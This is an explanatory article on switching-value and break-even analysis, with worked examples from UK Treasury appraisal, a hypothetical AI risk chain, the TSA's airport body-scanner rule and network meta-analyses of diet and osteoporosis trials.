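# Switching-value analysis of AI risk estimates: how far an input must move before the estimate crosses a tolerance line

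## What a switching value is and how it is calculated

A switching value is the value of one input at which the decision based on a calculation flips, with the other inputs held fixed. Economists who assess public spending use the term for, say, the building cost at which a worthwhile project stops being worthwhile. Health economists call the same calculation threshold analysis, which YHEC's *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), a short entry from a health economics consultancy, describes as looking for an input's "tipping point". Analysts of security rules tend to call the switching value a break-even value. All of this belongs to sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change a calculation's inputs to see how far the answer moves, but here they start from the answer at which the decision changes and solve for the input.

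Switching-value analysis could apply to claims made by companies that develop advanced AI models. A developer may claim that the chance of its model contributing to some grave harm, such as a biological attack, is low enough to accept. A reviewer outside the developer's team then has to judge how wrong the underlying figures could be before the claim fails. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts an AI system because its risk score of 0.18, based on testing and field data, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The score would have to be 39% higher to reach the threshold. Whether that is a lot depends on which measurements and assumptions produced the score and how far off each could be, and the example includes neither.

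### Estimates, lines and decision rules

A risk estimate is the estimated probability of a harm over a stated period, or the expected amount of harm. A tolerance line is the level of risk above which a developer may not deploy a system, or may deploy it only with further safeguards. Older industries have numerical tolerance lines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two from British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. These lines differ by a factor of 100, so a claim that a plant is "below the line" needs to specify which one.

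The decision rule fixes which figure the reviewer compares with the line. In the 0.18 example it is a single score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for biological risk, based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Analysts give the uplift at each stage of an attack a range of possible values. A computer then draws from those ranges many times and calculates the overall uplift for each draw (a Monte Carlo simulation). The model crosses the line if the 90th percentile of the results, which one draw in ten exceeds, is above a ratio that the rule-makers fixed beforehand, for example a doubling. A model whose median result is well below a doubling could still fail, and inputs have less room to move, because the 90th percentile reaches the line before the median does. According to the paper, the measurements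 that the rule needs do not exist yet.

A central estimate is the single figure an analyst gives for an uncertain quantity, but analysts define it differently. In the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, it is the most likely value, although analysts may sometimes use the expected value instead. The expected value, or mean, is the sum of all possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Other analysts prefer the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below.

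The mean and median can be far apart when a few of the possible values are very large. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects collected the cost records of 5,303 IT projects for the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The median overrun, measured from the final business case, was 0%. The mean was 42%, even after the analysts excluded the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. A planner could call either figure the central estimate, but using the median would make the typical IT budget look sound.

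An input's plausible range is the span of values it could reasonably have, given the evidence. Its switching factor is its switching value divided by its central estimate, so a factor of 10 means the input would have to be ten times its central estimate for the risk estimate to reach the tolerance line. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses the term "switching ratio" for the same quantity.

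### Option Willow

*Examples of appraisal calculations*, published in June 2026 by HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, shows each step in a worked example. It follows an imaginary proposal, Option Willow, which would improve a public service over five years. Willow needs an investment of £2.0 million at the start. Each year after that, it brings benefits and has costs in wages, equipment and environmental damage.

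Before adding anything up, the Treasury removes general inflation from the yearly figures. It then divides each one by 1.035 for every year that it lies in the future, because people prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. The results are present values, which one can add and subtract. Willow's benefits come to £3.540 million and its running costs to £0.958 million, so that

net value = 3.540 − (2.000 + 0.958) = £0.582 million.

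Willow is worthwhile on these figures because the net value is above zero. To find the switching value of the investment, one sets the net value to zero and solves for the investment:

investment = 3.540 − 0.958 = £2.582 million.

The investment can therefore grow by £582,000, or 29%, before Willow stops paying for itself. The Treasury notes that you can find this figure just as well by trial and error, entering larger investments into the spreadsheet until the net value is zero.

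The Treasury calculates only this one switching value, but its tables contain enough data to calculate the others. It tests Willow with equipment costs 20% and 40% above the forecast, and each 20% step lowers the net value by about £75,000. It would take 7.76 such steps to use up £582,000, so the switching value for equipment costs is about 155% above the forecast. The same calculation for the other inputs gives the following.

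| Input | Present value | Change that brings the net value to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | £3,540,000 | 16% lower |
| Initial investment | £2,000,000 | 29% higher |
| Wages | £406,000 | 143% higher |
| Equipment | £375,000 | 155% higher |
| Environmental costs | £177,000 | 329% higher |

Willow's net value is a plain sum, so the percentage by which an input can move is £582,000 divided by that input's present value, and larger items have smaller margins. Environmental costs could quadruple and Willow would still come out ahead, but that reflects their small share of the budget, not how accurately they were measured.

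The UK government asks departments to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and to show them alongside the main results. It suggests solving for the point where the net value turns negative, as with Willow, and the point where a rival option overtakes the preferred one. Departments are not allowed to reject a proposal merely because its priced benefits are smaller than its costs, since it may have large benefits that nobody can price. In that case, the Green Book asks the analyst to work out what the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, and to explain from past evidence whether a value of that size is likely.

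Some inputs have two switching values. The OECD gives the example of a nuclear power plant with about six years of construction costs, forty years of income and then a very long period of decommissioning. With no discounting, the plant loses money because the decommissioning cost counts in full. Raising the discount rate reduces the weight of that cost, and the plant breaks even at 2.25%. Above 5.25% it loses money again, because the discounted income no longer covers the construction costs. The British government's rate of 3.5% lies between these two values, so the switching factors from that rate are 0.64 and 1.5. An analyst who tested only rates above 3.5% would miss the lower switching value.

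The OECD also warns that the calculation alone does not show how likely the rate is to stay between 2.25% and 5.25%, and the same limitation applies to Willow. When the OECD simulates the plant, it gives the discount rate a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 2.5 percentage points, based on a survey of experts. The switching values are only 1.25 points below and 1.75 points above the central rate, so ordinary disagreement among experts is enough to change the answer in either direction.

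### Setting the distance against past errors

Willow's 29% therefore needs a comparison, and the natural one is the size of forecasters' past errors. In public spending, planners have long tended to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. The Treasury calls this optimism bias, and departments must correct for it by adding a percentage to their cost forecasts. A department with no data of its own can use generic percentages. HM Treasury illustrates this with another imaginary proposal, Option Spruce, a £100 million piece of non-standard civil engineering. The upper-bound adjustment for that kind of work is 66%, which raises the forecast to £166 million.

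Willow is not a civil engineering project, but if it were one of this kind, its investment would rise from £2.0 million to £3.32 million. This would exceed the switching value of £2.582 million, which is 29% above the original investment, so the net value would fall from £582,000 to −£738,000.

The "upper bound" figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, the guidance from which the 66% comes, are average overruns, not worst cases. The consultants Mott MacDonald found them in past projects at the stage of the outline business case, when plans are still rough. An average overrun for this kind of project would therefore exceed a margin of 29%. The guidance tells planners to start with the upper figure and lower it as they show, with evidence, that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. They aim to reach a lower figure, 6% for this kind of work, by the time they sign a contract, and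 a margin of 29% easily covers that. The type of project matters as much as the stage. Willow would narrowly survive the upper figure for standard buildings, which is 24%, but not the 44% for standard civil engineering.

The UK government's larger record of transport projects allows a finer comparison. For bridges and tunnels at the outline stage, the median cost overrun is 20%, the mean is 32%, and one project in five overruns by more than 79%. If Willow were a bridge, its 29% margin would lie between the median and the mean. It would more likely than not turn out worthwhile, but adding the average overrun to its budget would make its costs exceed its benefits. The verdict therefore depends on whether the reader uses the median or the mean.

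Benefits have an even smaller margin, 16%, and here Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any adjustment. HM Treasury advised planners in that position to calculate switching values and to ask of each one, "How likely is this?" Planners can now answer that question for transport projects. At the final business case, the median shortfall in benefits is 30% for railways, 14% for bridges and tunnels and 7% for roads. A project with Willow's margin would fail with the median railway shortfall, pass narrowly with the median for bridges and tunnels, and pass easily with the median for roads.

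AI risk estimates have no record of this sort behind them, because nobody has several hundred forecast catastrophes to compare with what happened afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) counts the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation of using risk lines for AI. It also raises a worry that road planners would recognise, that a company has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates once a line decides whether it may go ahead. Without a history of outcomes, the plausible range of each input has to come from other sources, such as experiments, comparison with similar events or expert judgement. Reviewers therefore have reason to scrutinise that range at least as closely as the central estimate.

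### A risk estimate built as a chain

Willow's inputs are added together, but estimates of AI risk are more often products, because a catastrophe needs several things to happen in turn. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, the factors include how often an actor attempts an attack in a year, the chance of success at each tactic the attack requires, and the damage a successful attack does. A hypothetical four-step chain shows how switching values behave in such a model.

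Suppose a developer estimates a chance of 0.2 that some capable group attempts a biological attack in a given year. If a group tries, there is a chance of 0.1 that it gets useful help out of the model despite the safeguards. With that help it has a chance of 0.05 of producing a working weapon, and if it succeeds in that, there is a chance of 0.1 that the attack does harm on the scale that the tolerance line is about. Then

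0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 a year. Let the line be 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimate is below the line by a factor of 10.

The switching value of the production step is the line divided by the product of the other three inputs: 0.001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.5. That is ten times the central estimate of 0.05, so the switching factor is 10. The factor is also 10 for the other steps. If R is the estimate, T is the line and x is any one input, the product of the remaining inputs is R ÷ x, so the switching value of x is T ÷ (R ÷ x), which equals x × (T ÷ R). The switching factor is therefore T ÷ R for every input. In a pure product, the factors measure only how far the estimate is from the line, so they can't be used to identify the weak input.

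The inputs differ in how far each one could plausibly move. The ranges in this table are invented, like the rest of the chain.

| Step | Central estimate | Ten times that | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group attempts an attack | 0.2 | 2 (impossible) | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| It gets past the safeguards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| It produces a weapon | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| The harm reaches the line's scale | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.4 |

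The chance of an attempt has no switching value, because it would have to reach 2 for the estimate to meet the tolerance line, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if an attempt were certain every year, the estimate would rise only to 1 in 2,000, half the line. The developer could be badly wrong about how many dangerous groups exist and the claim would still hold, provided the other three figures are right. But if the input were the expected number of attempts a year, as in models that count attempts per actor, it could reach 2 and would have a switching value. A reviewer has to check which of the two an input is before calling it safe.

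The safeguards and the scale of harm have switching values of exactly 1. The estimate would touch the line only if the safeguards failed every time, or if every attack did the full harm, and neither plausible range comes near that. Production is different. Its switching value of 0.5 is inside its range of 0.01 to 0.6, so on the evidence assumed here the developer could be wrong about this one step by enough to flip the decision. A reviewer with a week to spend should spend most of it there. (Several inputs can also be wrong at once, each by less than a factor of 10, and that needs a different calculation.)

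The choice between mean and median also affects switching values. Suppose the 0.05 for production is the median of five experts' answers, which were 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.156. If the developer had used the mean, the estimate for the whole chain would be about 3 in 10,000 and the switching factor of every input would drop from 10 to 3.2, even though no expert changed an answer. A single pessimist among five can account for two thirds of the apparent safety margin, so whether an estimate is a mean or a median is one of the first things for a reviewer to ask about.

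### Sums and alternative paths

Few real risk models are a single chain. Suppose the group in the example also has a 0.05 chance of stealing a copy of the AI model and removing its safeguards. The rest of the chain is the same, so this path adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 in 10,000. That brings the total to 1.5 in 10,000, ignoring the small chance that a group manages both.

Now the switching factors differ. The chances of an attempt, of production and of large-scale harm appear on both paths, so raising any of them raises the whole total, and their factor is 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7. The chance of getting past the safeguards affects only the original path, which would have to grow from 1 to 9.5 in 10,000, a factor of 9.5. The factor for theft is 18, because the theft path would have to grow from 0.5 to 9 in 10,000. As with Willow's environmental costs, an input that affects only a small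 path has a large factor simply because the path is small.

The stolen copy also lowers the switching value of production from 0.5 to 0.33, although nobody has learned anything new about weapons. A developer who leaves out a real path will therefore overstate how far every input in the model can move before the estimate crosses the line, and checking the listed inputs one at a time will not reveal the omission.

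With more branches, the algebra gets awkward and analysts turn to software. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by conditional probabilities. An analyst changes the probabilities at the network's starting points, sees which changes move the final risk most, and uses the result to decide how much of each variable is tolerable. This is nearly a search for switching values, though the paper does not call it that, and it can handle shared inputs and alternative paths without algebra by hand.

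## Break-even analysis of security rules when the chance of attack is unknown

The developer in the four-step chain could at least guess how often a group attempts an attack. Agencies that write security rules often have no such figure, or none they will publish, and people estimating the risk of AI-assisted terrorism have the same problem. The agencies still have to say whether a rule is worth its cost, so they calculate a break-even rate, which is how often the rule would have to prevent an attack for its benefits to equal its costs. The rule is worthwhile if attacks of that kind would otherwise succeed at least that often. Someone still has to judge whether they would.

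### What Circular A-4 tells agencies to do

Since 1993 a presidential order has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and replaced with a new version in November 2023. Lisa Robinson, who studies cost-benefit analysis at Harvard, writes that the Trump administration rescinded the new version in January 2025, which restored the 2003 version.

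OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2003), much like the Green Book, recommends that agencies unable to put a monetary value on important benefits ask how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. The 2023 version kept that question and added advice about catastrophes. If an agency knows roughly how much damage a catastrophe would do, but not how far a rule would reduce its probability, it can calculate the reduction at which the rule breaks even. OMB also warned agencies against implying that they know whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs when they cannot know.

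The rescinded text also gives an example with two unknowns. A pollution rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss about two days of work or school each per year, but the agency does not know how many of those 200,000 days the rule would prevent or what a day is worth. The rule makes up the remaining $10 million if it prevents all of the missed days and each is worth $50, half of them at $100, or a tenth of them at $500. The break-even points form a curve. An agency that reports a single point on the curve has assumed a value for the other unknown, whether or not it says so.

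### The TSA's body scanners

In 2008 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing body scanners at US airports to screen passengers. The scanners can find non-metallic explosives that metal detectors miss. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that TSA should have asked for public comment first. One commenter on the draft rule asked for an estimate of how much the scanners reduce the chance of a successful attack or, alternatively, a break-even analysis. The final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), includes the break-even analysis.

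TSA assumes that a suicide bomber destroys an airliner and kills everyone on board. For an Airbus A320 with 156 places, 85% of them full, this means about 133 deaths. At $9.1 million per life, the value that the US transport department uses, the deaths cost $1,207 million. The aircraft and the emergency response add $98 million, for a total of $1,305 million. The scanners cost $204.57 million a year when TSA spreads the spending from 2008 to 2017 evenly at a 7% discount rate. Then

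1,305 ÷ 204.57 = 6.38,

so the scanners break even if they avert one such attack every 6.38 years. The figure is 5.25 years for a Boeing 737-700 and 23.5 years for an Airbus A380, the largest plane that TSA considered. TSA describes the A380 as the kind of plane that typically flies international routes. For the medium-sized planes on popular domestic routes, the answer is between five and seven years.

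TSA concluded that the scanners were worth using. It argued that the calculation understates their benefits, because it leaves out public fear and damage to the wider economy, and that scanners also deter people from attempting attacks. But it did not estimate how often the scanners would avert an attack, saying only that such rare events are "difficult to measure with any level of certainty."

TSA listed four plots with non-metallic explosives between 2001 and 2012. Four in eleven years would easily exceed the break-even rate of one in 6.38 years if a scanner at an American airport could have stopped them all, but apparently it couldn't. The shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009 both boarded abroad. The bombs of 2010 were in printer cartridges, not on anyone's body. For 2012, TSA says that an al-Qaeda branch developed a new underwear bomb, but not that anyone tried to take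 it through an American checkpoint.

One organisation objected that no successful attack had come from a US airport since September 11, 2001, even before TSA introduced the scanners. TSA replied that the lack of attacks "lends support to the opposite conclusion." But if plots show that the threat is real, and the absence of attacks shows that security works, no record of plots or attacks could count against the rule.

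Another commenter argued that scanners would only redirect terrorists to other targets. TSA answered that it still has to protect aviation, which is true but doesn't correct the break-even calculation for redirected attacks. If half of the attacks that the scanners keep off planes happened elsewhere with similar losses, the scanners would have to keep one attack off planes every 3.2 years to break even, instead of every 6.4 years.

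### Stewart and Mueller's answer

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, had done their own break-even analysis five years earlier. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, start from

net benefit = p × L × r − C,

where p is the number of attacks a year that would succeed if no security stopped them, L is the loss from each, r is the share of attacks that the scanners stop and existing security would not, and C is the yearly cost. Setting the net benefit to zero gives p = C ÷ (L × r). With a cost of $1.2 billion, a mean loss of $26 billion and a mean risk reduction of 7.5%, the break-even rate is 0.615 attacks a year, or one every 1.6 years.

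The 7.5% comes from a chain like the one in the previous section. Before boarding, a bomber has to get past ten layers of security, such as intelligence work and document checks, and each has a 90% chance of missing him. Passengers and crew then have a 50% chance of failing to stop him, the bomb has a 75% chance of going off, and the blast has a 75% chance of bringing down the plane. Multiplied together, these give a 9.8% chance of losing the plane. Scanners have a 50% chance of stopping him at each of three points: when he boards, when he tries to detonate the bomb, and when he needs a bomb big enough to destroy the plane. He gets past all three one time in eight, so the chance of losing the plane falls to 1.2%, a reduction of 8.6 percentage points. Stewart and Mueller use a range of 5% to 10% around that figure. The reduction looks small because about nine attacks in ten would fail without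 scanners. The model assumes that scanners stop seven in eight of the rest, which is generous.

The loss estimate is also generous. Stewart and Mueller set the lower bound at $2 billion, roughly the direct cost of losing 300 people and a large plane. For the upper bound, they take 0.3% of US GDP, the low end of one estimate of the damage from the September 11 attacks, and round it up to $50 billion. Their mean of $26 billion is halfway between the two bounds.

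### Which inputs account for the difference

TSA's break-even rate of one attack every 6.4 years counts only attacks that the scanners avert. Stewart and Mueller's rate of one every 1.6 years counts all the attacks that would succeed if there were no security, and the scanners avert only 7.5% of these. Converted to TSA's terms, their rate is 0.615 × 0.075, or 0.046 attacks averted a year, which is one every 22 years. This is easier to meet than TSA's own break-even rate for every aircraft except the A380. Stewart and Mueller blur the distinction themselves by writing that the scanners must "deter or foil" more than one attack every two years, and several commenters on TSA's draft repeated the claim in that form.

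The table applies Stewart and Mueller's formula to TSA's A320 case. TSA's method is equivalent to setting r at 100%, because it counts only attacks that the scanners prevent.

| Input | TSA, A320 | Stewart and Mueller | Effect on the break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $204.57 million | $1,200 million | 5.9 times higher |
| Loss per attack | $1,305 million | $26,000 million | 19.9 times lower |
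| Share of attacks the scanners stop | 100% | 7.5% | 13.3 times higher |
| Break-even rate | one in 6.4 years | one in 1.6 years | 3.9 times higher |

Two of the differences are large and partly cancel out. Stewart and Mueller's loss is twenty times TSA's because it includes damage to the wider economy, which lowers the break-even attack rate. The 7.5% raises it by a factor of 13. The costs differ because Stewart and Mueller scaled up an early TSA figure of $650 million a year for the first 1,000 scanners to the 1,800 that TSA then planned, but TSA ended up with about 793. TSA also cut its estimate of staff costs from $216 million a year to $117 million between the draft and the final rule, by counting only the hours that staff spend on the scanners. With the draft's total cost, the A320 figure would have been one attack every 4.4 years.

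A reader can also combine inputs from the two analyses. TSA's cost, with Stewart and Mueller's loss and risk reduction, gives a break-even rate of one attack every 9.5 years. Stewart and Mueller's cost and risk reduction, with TSA's loss for an A320, give twelve attacks a year. These results differ by a factor of more than 100, although each input has a published source and a reason behind it.

Both analyses also leave out people who drive because they dislike the scanners. Driving is much more dangerous than flying, and Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that earlier aviation security measures caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. TSA objected that the underlying study predates the scanners and covers much broader changes, such as the screening of all checked bags. That is a good reason not to use the 500 figure. But at TSA's value of $9.1 million per life, about 22 extra road deaths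 a year would cost as much as the scanners do, which would double the break-even rate. TSA said it had seen no credible evidence that the scanners measurably reduce demand for flights, but the number of extra drivers needed to cause 22 deaths may be too small to notice in airline figures.

### The case for break-even analysis, and the gap in it

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, presents break-even analysis as one way for analysts to help political leaders when an agency cannot price a benefit, while accepting that the leaders have the final say. Its example is adapted from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations and is the method's best-known defender. In his view an agency has to decide with the information it has, and refusing to regulate because the benefits are uncertain is also a decision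 about the benefits. Break-even analysis shows what people would have to believe to support the rule. They can argue about whether scanners stop one bombing every six years, but they have nothing to check in a claim that scanners are "essential". Sunstein would let the break-even test settle nearly every case in which an agency cannot price all the benefits, while OMB treats it as one aid among several.

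The scanner dispute partly supports him. Because both sides published their inputs, an outsider can see that much of the disagreement is about what the scanners cost, how much they add to existing security and how much damage an attack does, none of which depends on secret intelligence about terrorists.

However, every rule has a break-even rate, including rules against attacks that nobody will ever attempt. The rate cannot justify a rule unless it is compared with an estimate of how often the attacks would happen, and TSA did not make that comparison. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, their comments on the draft rule, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) objected that TSA had classified its analysis of how much the scanners reduce risk. They argued that an agency can publish such an analysis without revealing technical details or information about threats. They also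 wrote that independent studies find the scanners "fail overwhelmingly" to justify their costs, but this claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Two of the three had written the 2011 analysis, which is explicitly preliminary and does not estimate the attack rate either.

In 2017, the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, rejecting several challenges that the judges described as essentially objections to the loss of privacy.

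### Whether bounds can fill the gap

Sunstein replies that agencies often know a lower or upper bound on a rule's benefits even when they cannot estimate them. An agency should adopt a rule if its lowest plausible benefit is above the break-even point, and reject it if its highest plausible benefit is below that point. This works when the bounds are close together, or when the break-even point is far outside them.

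About seven years passed between September 2001 and the first scanners in 2008, and no bomber brought down a plane from a US airport in that time. If such attacks come at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in seven years is e^(−7λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is 0.43, so the record is hard to reconcile with more than one attack every 2.3 years, but it sets no lower bound above zero. TSA's break-even rates run from 0.04 to 0.19 attacks averted a year, and Stewart and Mueller's equivalent is 0.046. All of these are between zero and 0.43, so the record doesn't show whether the scanners break even. Bringing the upper bound below TSA's A320 rate would take about 19 years without an attack. Those years would also have to be without scanners, because a quiet year with scanners in place doesn't show what would have happened without them.

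One commenter did estimate a rate, suggesting that scanners would have prevented only two attacks in the previous twelve years, too few to justify the cost. On TSA's final figures, that rate of one attack every six years is just high enough for the scanners to pay for themselves if the target is an A320, but not quite high enough if it is a 737-700. Two attacks are also too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from one attack in 50 years to one in less than two. If the commenter meant the shoe and underwear bombers, the count for American scanners should be zero, because both men boarded abroad.

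Bounds on the other inputs allow a slightly stronger conclusion. The scanners break even at 0.24 attacks a year with Stewart and Mueller's highest loss and highest risk reduction, and at twelve a year with the lowest of each. Anyone confident that there would be fewer than one attack every four years, counting those that existing security would stop, can therefore reject scanners costing $1.2 billion without settling the arguments about loss and risk reduction. At TSA's lower cost, the threshold is one attack every 24 years, and it is much harder to be confident that attacks would be rarer than that.

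Stewart and Mueller also ran Monte Carlo simulations of the cases between these extremes, using three different shapes of distribution for losses and risk reductions. For a 90% chance that the scanners are worth the money, there would have to be 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year, depending on the shape. At 0.34 to 0.41 attacks a year, the chance is only 10%. Stewart and Mueller suggest that a decision-maker may want to be 90% certain of a net benefit before spending billions. Someone more worried about leaving passengers unprotected might want to be 90% certain that the scanners waste money before refusing them, and would reject them only if attacks were rarer than 0.34 to 0.41 a year. The attack rates at which these two standards are met differ by a factor of four to eight, although the evidence is the same. The simulation does not estimate how likely any of these attack rates is.

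## How wrong the evidence must be before a treatment recommendation changes

TSA had to judge its scanners with almost no record of attacks. Agencies that recommend medical treatments usually have randomised trials, sometimes dozens, and much of the doubt is about whether the trials are right. Health economists call finding switching values "threshold analysis". They mostly use it for questions about price, but over the past ten years statisticians have also used it to ask how wrong the trials would have to be to change a recommendation.

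*A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* (Pieters, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual question in threshold analysis as the price at which a treatment becomes cost-effective. Health agencies often measure this by the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra years of life it gives, with a year in poor health counted as less than a full year. Suppose an agency pays up to £30,000 per QALY, and a new drug gives the average patient 0.2 QALYs more than the old one but needs £1,000 of extra monitoring. The added health is worth £6,000 to the agency, so the drug is cost-effective if it costs up to £5,000 more than the old one. If the trials overstated the benefit and the true gain is 0.15 QALYs, that limit falls to £3,500. Governments use such figures when they negotiate prices with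 drug companies.

A vaccine recommendation may depend on how common the disease is. If vaccinating a child costs $10 and prevents 80% of cases, and each prevented case is worth $2,000, the vaccine breaks even when one child in 160 would otherwise catch the disease (10 ÷ (2,000 × 0.8)). This is Stewart and Mueller's formula for body scanners with cases in place of attacks, but a health ministry can estimate the rate of disease by counting cases.

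### Biased trials and the best diet

Many conditions have several competing treatments, and nobody has tested all of them against each other. Network meta-analysis estimates their relative benefits by combining the trials that do exist. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, an analyst can estimate how A compares with C, then average this indirect estimate with the results of any trials that compared A and C directly. In the simplest case, the analyst recommends the treatment with the largest estimated benefit.

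Trials can be biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction. For example, patients who know they are getting the new treatment may report feeling better. Under a system called GRADE, reviewers rate the evidence on each pair of treatments as high, moderate, low or very low quality. A committee writing a guideline also needs to know whether a flaw could change its recommendation, which these separate ratings don't show. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) asked how large the bias in each comparison would have to be to change the recommendation, and which treatment would then rank first.

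They reanalysed 25 trials of weight-loss programmes. After twelve months, people on low-fat diets had lost an estimated 7.88 kg more than people on no diet, and people on low-carbohydrate diets 7.49 kg more, so low-fat diets won by 0.39 kg. Caldwell and colleagues then took the measured difference for one pair of groups, raised and lowered it in small steps by up to 5 kg, and recalculated the whole network at each step to see when the winner changed. They did this for all ten pairs, six of which are in the table. (LEARN is a programme that covers lifestyle, exercise, attitudes and nutrition.)

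| Comparison | Measured difference | Trials | GRADE rating | Error that changes the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fat over low-carb | 0.33 kg | 4 | Moderate | 0.9 kg |
| Low-fat over moderate diets | 1.84 kg | 4 | Moderate | 0.9 kg |
| Low-carb over moderate diets | 1.07 kg | 10 | Moderate | 1.0 kg |
| Low-carb over LEARN | 1.23 kg | 2 | Low | 4.5 kg |
| Low-carb over no diet | 9.34 kg | 1 | Moderate | none up to 5 kg |
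| Low-fat over LEARN | 4.00 kg | 2 | Low | none up to 5 kg |

The most suspicious figure is the 9.34 kg advantage of low-carb diets over no diet. It comes from a single trial, and the other trials together imply 5.16 kg. Yet moving it by 5 kg in either direction does not change the recommendation, because the choice between low-fat and low-carb diets depends mainly on the trials that compared them with each other or with moderate diets.

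In those trials, an error of about 1 kg is enough to make low-carb diets the recommended treatment, and Caldwell and colleagues take 1 kg as the largest plausible bias. There is some evidence for one of these errors. The estimated difference is 1.07 kg in trials that compared low-carb with moderate diets directly, but 2.05 kg, with a wide margin of error, in the rest of the network. Low-carb diets would become the recommended treatment at 2.07 kg.

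LEARN could become the recommended diet only if the trials comparing it with low-carb diets were wrong by 4.5 kg, and correcting them by that much would contradict the other trials. Caldwell and colleagues found that this correction raises a measure of misfit, which should be about 10 for ten pairs, from 11.3 to 20.4.

The GRADE ratings do not indicate how wrong the evidence must be before the recommendation changes. All three pairs with thresholds of about 1 kg were rated moderate, and none of the four pairs rated low could plausibly change the recommendation. Under GRADE's older definition, a "low" rating means that further research is likely to change the estimate, but the estimate may well change without changing the decision.

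A changed recommendation may also matter little to patients. Someone who chooses a low-fat diet when a low-carb one is slightly better may lose a few hundred grams less weight. Caldwell and colleagues would recommend the low-fat diet and add that low-carb is a good choice for anyone who dislikes low-fat. Thresholds don't measure how much worse the wrong choice would be, which value-of-information methods try to estimate.

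The recommendation for osteoporosis was weaker. Among ten treatments to prevent hip fractures, risedronate ranked first, with about a third of the odds of a fracture on placebo. But it had only a 45% chance of being the best of the ten, against 32% for teriparatide. Caldwell and colleagues measured errors here on the log odds ratio scale, where an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds ratio between two treatments by 1.65. For six of the 16 pairs of treatments with direct evidence, an error of 0.5 or less in that evidence could change the recommendation. These six included the only pair whose evidence was rated high under GRADE.

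Each of the six pairs compares one drug against vitamin D plus calcium. For four of the drugs, the network contains no other comparison, so no other trial could reveal an error in that result. Changing these results doesn't change the measure of misfit, so their agreement with the rest of the evidence doesn't show that they are right.

Teriparatide has the smallest threshold. If its only trial understated its advantage by 0.3 on the log odds ratio scale, it would replace risedronate as the recommended treatment. Caldwell and colleagues think a bias of this size is unlikely, because research on past trials has found smaller ones for outcomes like hip fractures, which doctors can confirm objectively. That research indicates how large an error is plausible, as the record of cost overruns did for Option Willow. But a trial can also be wrong by chance. The teriparatide trial's log odds ratio is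 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual allowance for chance error) from −0.69 to 2.12, so an error of 0.3 would not be surprising.

### Intervals within which the decision does not change

Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, brought chance error into the method and replaced the search in small steps with a formula. In a standard network meta-analysis, changing one trial's result changes every treatment's estimated effect in proportion. Let L be the lead of the recommended treatment over a rival, and h the amount by which that lead shrinks when one trial's result rises by one unit. The lead disappears when the result rises by

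u = L ÷ h.

If u is negative, the result has to fall instead. The analyst calculates u for every rival and keeps the value closest to zero on each side. These values are the thresholds, and the rival that produced each one becomes the new recommendation at that point.

In the diet example, h is how far the lead moves for each kilogram of error in a set of trials. Low-fat diets lead by 0.39 kg and the threshold for the trials of low-fat against low-carb is about 0.9 kg, so each kilogram of error in those trials moves the lead by a little over 0.4 kg. The thresholds differ because some trials influence the lead much more than others, whereas in the developer's four-step chain, where the inputs are multiplied, every input had the same switching factor.

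Adding the two thresholds to the trial's actual result gives what Phillippo and colleagues call a decision-invariant interval. The recommendation stays the same if the true result is anywhere inside it. They plot this interval next to the trial's 95% confidence interval. If the confidence interval extends beyond the invariant interval, ordinary chance error could change the recommendation; otherwise, only an error larger than the usual allowance for chance could. Large trials have narrow confidence intervals but can still be biased by more than that, so a confidence interval that fits inside doesn't rule out a bias large enough to change the recommendation. For the combined evidence on a pair of treatments, Phillippo and colleagues use the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the model is right.

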